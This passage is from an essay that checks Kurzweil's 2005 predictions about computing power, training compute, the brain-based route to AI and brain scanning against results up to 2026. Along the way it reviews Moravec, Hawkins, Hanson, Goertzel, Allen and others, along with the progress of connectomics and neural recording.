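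Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) by the end of the 2000s, or, as he wrote in chapter 3 of the book, early in the 2010s. His starting point was IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, with a planned speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁴ cps. At the end of 2010 the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-1A in China, ran at about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ cps, a quarter of the target. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ cps in November 2011, which was less than two years after the earlier date and in time for the later one. By 2020 the fastest machine, Japan's Fugaku, ran at more than forty times the target speed.

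The forecast for the $1,000 computer was clearly wrong. *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (2019) lists the Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a leading consumer graphics card from September 2018, at 13.4 trillion calculations per second. That is roughly 750 times slower than the predicted 10¹⁶, and the card alone cost about $1,000. If its speed had doubled in each of the next two years, it would still have been nearly 200 times too slow in 2020.

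Kurzweil's unadjusted projection gave 2025 for the same milestone, and that date has also passed. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought on average about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations per second, roughly a hundredth of what he had predicted. Reaching 10¹⁶ took about $115,000 worth of chips. Even with the best-value chip in the data, which Google has made for its own use and gets close to cost, it took about $45,000. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2037. Adjusting his $1,000 for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap somewhat, but would not come near closing it.

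For his earlier date of 2020, Kurzweil had counted on specialised chips to multiply performance per dollar by a thousand, and on idle computers to add another factor of a hundred or a thousand. The specialised chips arrived, and AI companies now buy them in huge numbers, but the calculation for 2025 already includes them, so they can't be counted again to rescue the forecast. Idle computers would provide little extra capacity if everyone wanted to run a brain-sized program at once, because few would be idle.

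Price has mattered less to AI development than Kurzweil's focus on $1,000 machines suggests, because developers have spent far more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the growth in computing. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts a leading chip of that generation at about 10¹⁵ calculations per second (cps). On these figures, the Memphis site could run about 150,000 programs that each need 10¹⁶ cps, or 150 that each need 10¹⁹.

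Software has also reduced the hardware a given task requires. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, on a test of competition mathematics, models limited to a ten-cent budget did about as well as models with a one-dollar budget had done three months earlier. Hardware could not have improved tenfold in three months.

### Running a brain-sized model and training one

Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ cps is the speed a computer needs to run a finished model of human intelligence in real time. Someone has to produce that model first, and if it learns from examples, as he expected, the learning takes its own computation, a total number of calculations that developers can spread over more machines or more time.

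Kurzweil assumed that a basic human education takes twenty years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. A computer running at his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) would be just fast enough to run the model at the human pace. It would therefore need the full twenty years to learn as much, and would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the few weeks that Kurzweil hoped for, developers would need several hundred times as much computing power, or well over 10¹⁸ cps.

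This estimate is probably too low for the neural networks that engineers build. For each example, training with backpropagation takes roughly three times as much computing as running the network, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each connection. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers also make many trial runs before they find a design and training data that work well, and a forecast based on a single successful run leaves out the computing used in those trials.

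However, developers pay to train a model only once. They can then copy it to other machines, so millions of users can share the cost of training, and each extra copy needs only enough computing to run. This is why missing the $1,000 target did not stop AI companies from building very capable systems. They could train a model in a data centre and let people use it over the internet, so users did not need to own a computer as powerful as a brain.

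Computers can now reach these totals, at least if 10¹⁶ is the right figure for the brain. At its full theoretical speed, the Memphis data centre would perform those 6 × 10²⁴ calculations in about seventy minutes.

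## Who else in the 2000s expected AI to come from the brain, and who disagreed?

Kurzweil took one of his estimates of the brain's computing power from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had been making similar forecasts since the 1970s. They agreed about the hardware trend, but Moravec relied much less on brain research. He used the brain to estimate how fast a computer needed to be, and expected roboticists to develop the programs themselves. Other forecasters hoped for a theory of the cortex or a working copy of somebody's brain, and some thought AI researchers should not wait for neuroscience.

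### Moravec's measuring stick

Moravec set out his calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina reports on about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second, and signals whether each one contains an edge or some movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do the same for one patch. Matching the retina therefore takes:

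10⁶ patches × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The check adds little support for that figure because it relies on Moravec's view that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would also have sounded plausible.

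Moravec's estimates had also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the 1970s he had estimated 10¹² operations per second by comparing switching operations in brains and circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. At first he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would connect a million processors within about ten years. When nobody paid for that, he began to predict when cheap computers would be fast enough, and by the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2030.

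That hardware forecast has held up well. According to Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10¹³ calculations per second, very close to Moravec's target. The comparison is rough because those are 16-bit calculations, while Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions. He did better than Kurzweil largely because he set a lower target.

Moravec used the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. His figure allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he considered too few to simulate one. He envisioned efficient programs that would do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without copying them. In a 1998 online exchange with Hanson, he said that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He proposed to develop robots from the bottom up,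 in stages parallel to the evolution of the brain. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he predicted robots with the abilities of a lizard around 2010, then a mouse, then a monkey, and then a human by 2040. The lizard-level household robots did not arrive on time.

Moravec wrote that if he was wrong and greater computing power was not enough, people would eventually find particular skills that robots could not learn even with computers as powerful as a whole brain. Kurzweil never offered as clear a test of his claim that engineers needed the brain's methods.

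The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer. If so, a funder could speed up the field by buying supercomputers for a few researchers and firing all the others. In his paper, Moravec had dismissed supercomputers because nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were so much cheaper. Yet he also expected large computers to train programs for many smaller machines, which would have justified the expense.

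### Hawkins and the theory of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins founded the handheld computer company Palm and then a neuroscience institute. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that brain researchers already had plenty of data but lacked a theory to explain it. Kurzweil expected better scans to lead quickly to good models, but if Hawkins was right, they might only add more data without providing the missing theory.

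Hawkins built his theory on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, looks much the same everywhere. Areas that handle vision, touch and language have similar layers and types of cell. Mountcastle inferred that they all perform the same basic operation, and Hawkins proposed that this operation is prediction. In his theory, the cortex stores sequences of patterns in a hierarchy, from simple features to whole objects and situations, and constantly uses them to predict what it will sense next. A person reaching for a door handle notices at once if it has moved, because the cortex had predicted where the hand would meet it.

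Hawkins wanted principles from the brain, as Kurzweil did, but far fewer of them. Kurzweil's plan required models of several hundred regions, whereas Hawkins's might need only a single cortical algorithm. He was not trying to build an artificial person, and would have left out the older parts of the brain that produce emotions and drives. He also criticised the neural networks of the day, most of which ignored timing and had little of the feedback common in the cortex. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to turn the theory into software, but today's leading AI systems did not come from that software.

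### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson expected AI to come from literal copies of human brains. In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", he compared the task to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who doesn't understand the software can still run it unchanged by writing an emulator that imitates the old machine. Similarly, someone who had a detailed enough brain scan and knew how each type of brain cell turns its inputs into outputs could run a mind without knowing how it thinks. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that this would need detailed scans, good models of cells, and fast, cheap computers. He was more interested in what would happen to wages once anyone could copy a skilled worker.

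In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute examined the engineering needed to emulate a brain on a computer. Researchers would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and image them. Software would trace every neuron through the images and work out the type and strength of each connection. A computer would then run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom stressed that this would require a complete enough inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not a theory of the whole system.

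Because it was unclear how detailed a model of the brain had to be, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. For each level, it extrapolated hardware trends to find the first year in which $1 million would buy a fast enough machine.

| What the simulation tracks | Calculations per second | Year predicted for a $1 million machine |
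|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

At a workshop the year before, most participants guessed that an emulation would need something between the second and fourth rows. The computing requirements in those rows differ by a factor of ten million, but the predicted dates differ by only 25 years because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that hardware would keep improving quickly. That assumption was too optimistic. By Epoch AI's figures, $1 million bought about 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second at the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the speed the roadmap predicted for 2019.

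Sandberg and Bostrom thought that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if the third row was detailed enough. They were more cautious than Kurzweil, whose single figure for uploading is near the bottom of their range. Their roadmap also didn't require the theory of the brain that he thought had to come first. Researchers could find the right level of detail by emulating small animals and checking whether the copies behaved like the originals.

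### AI without the neuroscientists

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that emulating the brain would work but take too long. In a talk published by a Terasem journal, Goertzel (2007) described two routes to AI. One was to learn how the brain works and emulate its processes, and the other was to design a mind with the methods of computer science. He estimated that the brain route would take until around 2040, because scientists did not understand higher-level thinking at all. He thought the computer science route might produce artificial general intelligence, his term for AI with broad abilities like a person's, by 2020 if somebody funded it properly. He thought his own project, Novamente, might achieve this in five years.

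Goertzel admitted that this route was riskier. Engineers who copy something that already works know that a solution exists, whereas he and others were inventing designs that might all fail. But they could move quickly because they would not have "the huge overhead of waiting for the neuroscientists to map the brain". Novamente's progress does not inspire much confidence in his date. He described the software as about 40 percent complete, with three full-time staff, and its simulated baby was learning to play fetch inside a video game engine. He also published a longer response to Kurzweil that year, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

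Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2020. But Goertzel was right that engineers could make rapid progress without first finding out how the brain thinks, though the systems they built looked little like his own design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also expected engineered AI to come before copied brains. He debated this at length with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. He was much less willing than Goertzel to name a date. Discussing Kurzweil's book that year in the comments under Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky wrote that fundamental breakthroughs are very hard to time and that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, could not be used to predict when they would come.

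Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, doubted that any approach, including reverse-engineering the brain, would produce human-level AI soon. He compared the problem to the great open problems of mathematics, where researchers can state exactly what they want but have no idea how to get it. In such cases he looked for easier questions that had to be answered first. AI had many of these, and he thought nobody could yet say much about how far away the goal was. He had worked on AI himself, including on a team of football-playing robots at Cornell, and considered the field lively and productive. But he saw no reason to assume that its progress would lead to human-level AI within a lifetime. When pressed for a guess, he said it would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

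Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson had confused not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still looked that way five years before they arrived. The same argument counts against Kurzweil's precise date. Aaronson's guess also fits poorly with his own metaphor, since someone who can't see the summit has no more reason to say "centuries" than "decades". Recent progress has made his guess look far too long.

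### How common was the brain route?

The surveys do not show a consensus behind reverse-engineering the brain. For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) questioned 21 attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. A majority favoured combining several approaches over relying on any one technique. Most also expected human-level AI within the coming decades, so researchers could share Kurzweil's optimism about dates without sharing his method. The sample was very small and, according to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, came from specialists in general AI, who were probably more optimistic than most computer scientists.

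A larger survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 asked 170 people which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. About 48% chose cognitive science, 42% chose algorithms learned from computational neuroscience, 40% chose artificial neural networks, and 29% chose whole brain emulation. No respondent from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers chose emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on general AI did. Learning from the brain was therefore fairly popular, while copying one was popular mainly among people who already specialised in forecasting or building general AI. These results don't show that researchers expected the brain to supply most of the software.

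### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had funded brain research since 2003 through the Allen Institute for Brain Science. In October 2011, he and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at his company Vulcan, published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review (Allen and Greaves, 2011). In it they argued against Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity. Their argument applies even more strongly to his 2029 date for human-level AI.

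Allen and Greaves first argued that faster computers only run existing programs faster, while Kurzweil's forecast needs much more capable programs. According to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin, they held that writing such programs requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which scientists had barely begun to acquire.

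Allen and Greaves also did not think that this understanding was growing exponentially. They argued that brain science advances irregularly, with occasional unpredictable discoveries that force researchers to rethink their assumptions. One such discovery was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons after repeated use.

Allen and Greaves called their main objection the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated, so each advance makes the next one harder. In a passage quoted by The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves said that the more closely researchers look at neurons, the more variation they find. The neurologist Steven Novella had made a similar point against Kurzweil the year before.

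AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument as a choice between three ways to get the software, all of which Allen and Greaves expected to fail by 2045:

- Scientists could work out in detail how the brain produces thought. The complexity brake makes this too slow.
- Engineers could duplicate a brain from scans. They would still need to know how the parts behave and work together, and that knowledge is subject to the same brake. Allen and Greaves illustrated this with a bird, in an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated: a complete diagram of its anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight.
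- AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. Their programs were still brittle and narrow, and Allen and Greaves thought the brake would slow this work as well.

Allen and Greaves concluded that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

Allen's complexity brake describes much of biology reasonably well, but progress need not slow down, because the number of researchers and the quality of their instruments can grow too. A neuroscientist who wants to explain everything in the brain will also keep finding more to explain, while an engineer can stop as soon as a model is useful, as Watts did with his noise suppressor. AI Impacts complained that Allen had made only qualitative claims, and that we cannot tell whether people will reach a goal by a particular year just from knowing that progress is slow and the goal is distant.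 It had made nearly the same complaint about Kurzweil.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. He agreed with Allen and Greaves that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics, but he used his gas analogy again, saying that individual technology projects are as unpredictable as single molecules while the overall trend is smooth. This is a fair defence of his charts of computing prices, but it gives little support to his claims about brain science, because he had no comparable chart of how well the brain was understood.

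They had also warned that such trends can end. Kurzweil replied that they were confusing one technology with the whole field. Engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes forever, but as they approached the limit they developed transistors, and computing continued to improve.

Kurzweil cited an example of software progress from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, which shows that software can improve much faster than hardware. But Grötschel's problem had an exact mathematical definition, so researchers could measure each improvement, and nobody had a comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence. The better algorithms also came from mathematics, not from studying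 the brain.

Allen and Greaves had also written that evolution and the environment refine every circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil replied with his argument that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each circuit. But billions of circuits could start from one design and become different through learning, which is enough to make a mature brain hard to decipher.

Kurzweil finally argued that Allen had mistaken reverse-engineering for a plan to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. The misunderstanding is excusable, because ten years earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had told the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that people would ultimately "scan and understand all of its tens of trillions of connections". Lanier had pointed out that few important algorithms speed up in proportion to the hardware. Kurzweil answered that the brain works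 in real time with components at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so efficient methods must exist and researchers could find them by examining the brain.

### Does the software require a theory of intelligence?

The dispute over the complexity brake matters most if engineers must understand human thought before they can match it. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory, so such understanding isn't strictly necessary. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of animals, so engineers might still need some understanding to finish in a reasonable time.

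The technologist Lincoln Cannon immediately challenged the assumption in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning allows people to model and simulate systems they do not understand. Hanson's essay and the Oxford roadmap relied on the same idea. Allen and Greaves's bird analogy partly answers it, since a wiring diagram alone does not show what each part does. However, accurately modeling every type of neuron is a much smaller goal than developing a theory of cognition. The complexity brake could delay that modeling too, but the delay would come from slow progress in cell biology, not in understanding cognition.

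Machine learning offered better evidence against the assumption, and some of it was already old in 2011. Moravec wrote in 1998 that programmers at the end of the 1980s had designed detectors by hand for the parts of each printed letter. Once computers were about ten times as fast, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. It could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. Its designers understood the training procedure and the statistics, but they did not need to know how people recognise words.

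Allen and Greaves could fairly have answered that each of these programs did one narrow job. Nobody in 2011 had shown that training on examples would lead to general abilities. But Yudkowsky had taken the possibility seriously in a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk. He wrote that Moore's law steadily makes it easier to build AI without a deep understanding of cognition, because more computing power lets people rely more on brute force. He considered this dangerous because the builders might not be able to control what they had made.

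Kurzweil's position was less firm than the exchange suggests. He told Allen that he was looking for methods from biology that could "accelerate work in AI", much of which had progressed without significant insight into the brain. If brain research only speeds up AI, a slowdown in neuroscience does not stop AI, but the date for human-level AI then depends largely on how fast AI research moves by itself. Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves had estimated that. Developers have since trained large neural networks to do far more than any program could in 2011, while understanding little about how the networks work internally. This counts heavily against the claim that the science has to come first.

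## How far had brain scanning and brain modelling got by 2026?

Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to have working models of every region of the brain by about 2025, or by the late 2020s in a looser version of his forecast. He based this schedule on the claim that brain scanning doubles in power every year. At that rate, scanning would have become about a million times more powerful between 2005 and 2025, and about two million times by 2026.

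"Brain scanning" covers several technologies, which have improved at very different speeds. None has doubled every year. The scanners Kurzweil charted, which image the brains of living people from outside the skull, have improved least.

### Scanning living people

In chapter 4, Kurzweil claimed that the resolution of non-invasive scanners was doubling about every twelve months "per unit volume". A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures one combined signal from each. By this measure, resolution doubles when the volume of a voxel halves.

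In 2005, the year Kurzweil's book appeared, Voit and Frahm tested the limits of fMRI's resolution in *Echo train shifted multi-echo FLASH for functional MRI of the human brain*. They scanned volunteers watching a flickering checkerboard, using voxels of 0.135 cubic millimetres. They also got good results from cubes half a millimetre across (0.125 cubic millimetres), but below that size the signal was too weak. They could image only one slice of the brain at a time.

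Eighteen years later, *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla* (Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) described a scanner whose smallest voxels for functional imaging were 0.35 millimetres across, or 0.043 cubic millimetres, over a limited part of the brain. It could cover the whole brain with voxels 0.56 millimetres across.

The smallest voxel had therefore shrunk to about a third of its former volume. Yearly doubling would have shrunk it by a factor of 262,000, to a cube about 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, smaller than the cell bodies of many neurons. This comparison understates the advance, because the newer machine can image a whole brain almost as finely as Voit and Frahm could image one slice. But everyday practice has changed even less. Voit and Frahm gave 3-millimetre cubes as the conventional standard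 in 2005, and Feinberg and colleagues gave the same size for typical studies in 2023.

Silvia Bunge, a psychologist who uses the new scanner, told Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley that one of its voxels contains about 850 neurons, compared with 600,000 on a standard hospital machine. Researchers can now tell which layer of the cortex is active, which helps them work out whether a signal comes from the senses or from other parts of the cortex. They still can't see what individual neurons are doing.

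fMRI tracks blood rather than neurons, which limits its resolution however good the magnets get. *Scaling the mountains*, an article on very powerful scanners, puts the method's natural limit at the distance between capillaries, about 40 to 50 micrometres. If the smallest voxels of 2005 had halved in volume every year, they would have reached that limit around 2015. Kurzweil knew that fMRI measures neurons only indirectly, and he didn't expect it to be enough to reverse-engineer the brain. But he used how such scanners had improved as evidence that the tools for studying the brain were improving exponentially.

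Researchers are still trying stronger magnets. The *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that Kâmil Uğurbil's group at the University of Minnesota has shown major gains at 10.5 tesla. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) assessed whether functional imaging is feasible at a still higher field. Feinberg and colleagues warned that such machines cost far more and that their magnetic fields are harder to keep uniform. These machines also heat tissue more, which restricts how researchers can use them.

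### Recording from single neurons

Researchers usually have to put electrodes into the brain to record from single neurons. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They calculated that researchers would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years if this rate continued.

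That forecast has held up well. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) reports that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. Many laboratories use Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with thousands of recording sites along their length. Each site picks up several neurons, and several sites pick up each neuron, so software has to work out which neuron produced each spike.

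Growth may also have sped up. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) put the capacity of electrode arrays at about 250 neurons. Doubling every 7.4 years would have raised that to under 800 by 2025, but the best recordings had reached several thousand. xcorr's 2021 blog post *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* used a model that allows the growth rate to rise, and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then redid the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. The estimate depends partly on the statistical method, since giving more weight to the largest recordings produces faster growth. The Stevenson Lab's running tally, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives a doubling time of about seven years.

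Optical methods have improved faster. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, so researchers breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows as calcium rises, then film the brain through a microscope. By xcorr's estimate, the number of neurons recorded this way doubles in slightly under two years, helped by cheap light sensors from the mobile phone and telecommunications industries.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the fullest recent survey of progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. It reports that calcium imaging has grown from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex, still only about 1% of the neurons in a mouse brain. The method typically captures between one and thirty images a second, too few to separate the individual spikes of many neurons.

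Researchers can avoid this problem with dyes or proteins that respond directly to voltage. Kurzweil described a camera of this type at the University of Pennsylvania in 2005. It could follow about a hundred cells, and its designers hoped to reach a thousand. He was, if anything, too cautious about this method, because others have since followed tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish at close to the speed of individual spikes, though only for short periods.

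Zanichelli and colleagues multiplied the number of neurons in each recording by the sampling rate, to account for the trade-off between the two. The best result had improved about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for the price-performance of graphics chips. Doubling every year would have produced a 130,000-fold gain.

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons of a tiny worm. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) extrapolated recording trends and estimated that recording a whole mouse brain was between two decades and a century away. In people, researchers record from single neurons only in medical settings and in very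 small areas.

### Mapping dead tissue

Scanning is easier when the brain doesn't have to survive. Researchers use the method that Sandberg and Bostrom described, cutting the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing them with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

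In 2005 the only animal with a complete connectome was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues had published the connectome in 1986 after fifteen years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine sections from several worms.

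| Tissue | Year | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm | 1986 | About 300 | Complete, but assembled from several animals |
| Brain of a fruit fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 | Complete |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 | Complete and proofread |
| One cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | Traced by software; 104 neurons fully proofread |
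| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | About 120,000 | Traced by software; a small share proofread |
| Brain and nerve cord of an adult male fruit fly | 2025 | More than 160,000 | Complete and proofread |

The mouse map is especially useful because the MICrONS team had first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the mapped neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a cell did with how it was connected. The map covers about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and the human sample covers less than a millionth of a person's. Several teams have also imaged the whole brain of a young zebrafish and are now proofreading the results.

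The largest complete connectome grew about 470-fold in number of neurons from the worm to the FlyWire fly. Measured from 2005, it doubled roughly every two years. If it had doubled every year, researchers would have mapped a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons by 2023. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2% to 3% of the total.

Cost is a large part of the problem, though it has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of what mapping a whole mouse brain would require. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another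 $7–21 billion. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion.

Proofreading should become much cheaper. The latest AI tracing methods make at most a tenth as many of the most important errors as earlier ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the new methods bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging. AI is speeding up connectomics, whereas Kurzweil had expected brain research to speed up AI.

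Researchers have mapped cubic-millimetre samples from very few of the brain's several hundred regions. That is a shortfall even if, as Kurzweil could reasonably argue, his plan never called for a complete map and a cubic millimetre might be enough for one patch of cortex.

The table compares these rates over the 21 years from 2005 to 2026.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Gain over 21 years at that rate |
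|---|---|---|
| Brain scanning, as Kurzweil claimed | 1 year | 2.1 million times |
| Neurons filmed at once with optical methods | Just under 2 years | About 1,500 times |
| Neurons in the largest complete connectome, 2005–2024 | About 2.1 years | About 900 times |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes, fastest estimate | 3.6 years | 57 times |
| The same, Stevenson's 2021 estimates | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 13 to 25 times |
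| The same, Stevenson and Kording's original estimate | 7.4 years | 7 times |
| Finest resolution of fMRI, 2005–2023 | About 11 years | Less than 4 times |

The thousandfold gain in the optical and connectome figures over two decades is impressive by the standards of most sciences, but Kurzweil expected a gain that large in one decade.

### Did anyone build the nanobots?

Kurzweil predicted that blood-cell-sized robots for scanning the brain would be ready during the 2020s, and he called this forecast conservative. Nobody has built one that can scan a brain.

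Two inventions from 2025 can each do part of what Kurzweil's proposed brain-scanning nanobots would do. A team led from Cornell University made a wireless implant about 300 micrometres long that recorded electrical activity in a mouse's brain for a year. It is around forty times as long as a blood cell is wide, and researchers have to insert it into the brain. At MIT, Deblina Sarkar's group attached electronic devices about 10 micrometres across to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices into inflamed parts of the brain, where the devices could stimulate nearby neurons.

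The MIT devices use an ingenious way to get through the capillary wall, and they are close to the size Kurzweil had in mind. But they only stimulate neurons, and he needed robots that record from them and transmit the results. With three years left in the decade, such robots now look far out of reach.

### What happened to the models Kurzweil cited?

The later history of these models is fairly encouraging, but none of them led to a model of a whole brain.

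Lloyd Watts's model of hearing had the most commercial success. His company, Audience, went public in 2012, and the electronics firm Knowles bought it in 2015. But the realistic model of the whole auditory pathway that Watts had thought possible by 2020 does not seem to have appeared, and a company that sells noise suppressors has little reason to pay for one once its product works.

Kurzweil was right that the University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum would be easy to enlarge. In 2013 Michael Mauk's group used graphics chips to run a version with more than a million cells. It reproduced the blinking experiment about as well as the smaller one, and it learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in machine learning. In 2020 a Japanese team simulated a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, on the K computer.

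The Japanese simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer, which was fast enough to simulate an entire brain by Kurzweil's estimate. His estimate was for functional simulation, so this result doesn't refute it, but nobody has found a way to reproduce what most brain regions do without simulating their individual neurons. Programmers can enlarge a model of the cerebellum by repeating the same circuit, which would not work for a region whose parts differ.

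Ted Berger's artificial hippocampus also progressed, from tests on slices of rat brain to tests on people. In 2018 Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a version on eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A computer recorded each patient's hippocampus during a memory task and learned which patterns of firing went with correct answers. When it stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns, the patients' memory scores improved by roughly a third.

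If larger trials confirm this result, the device could help many people, but like Berger's original chip, it would not explain how memory works. It also worked with a living hippocampus instead of replacing one.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two much larger projects tried to build detailed simulations from the cells up. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005, the year of Kurzweil's book, to build a digital simulation of a rodent brain. In 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

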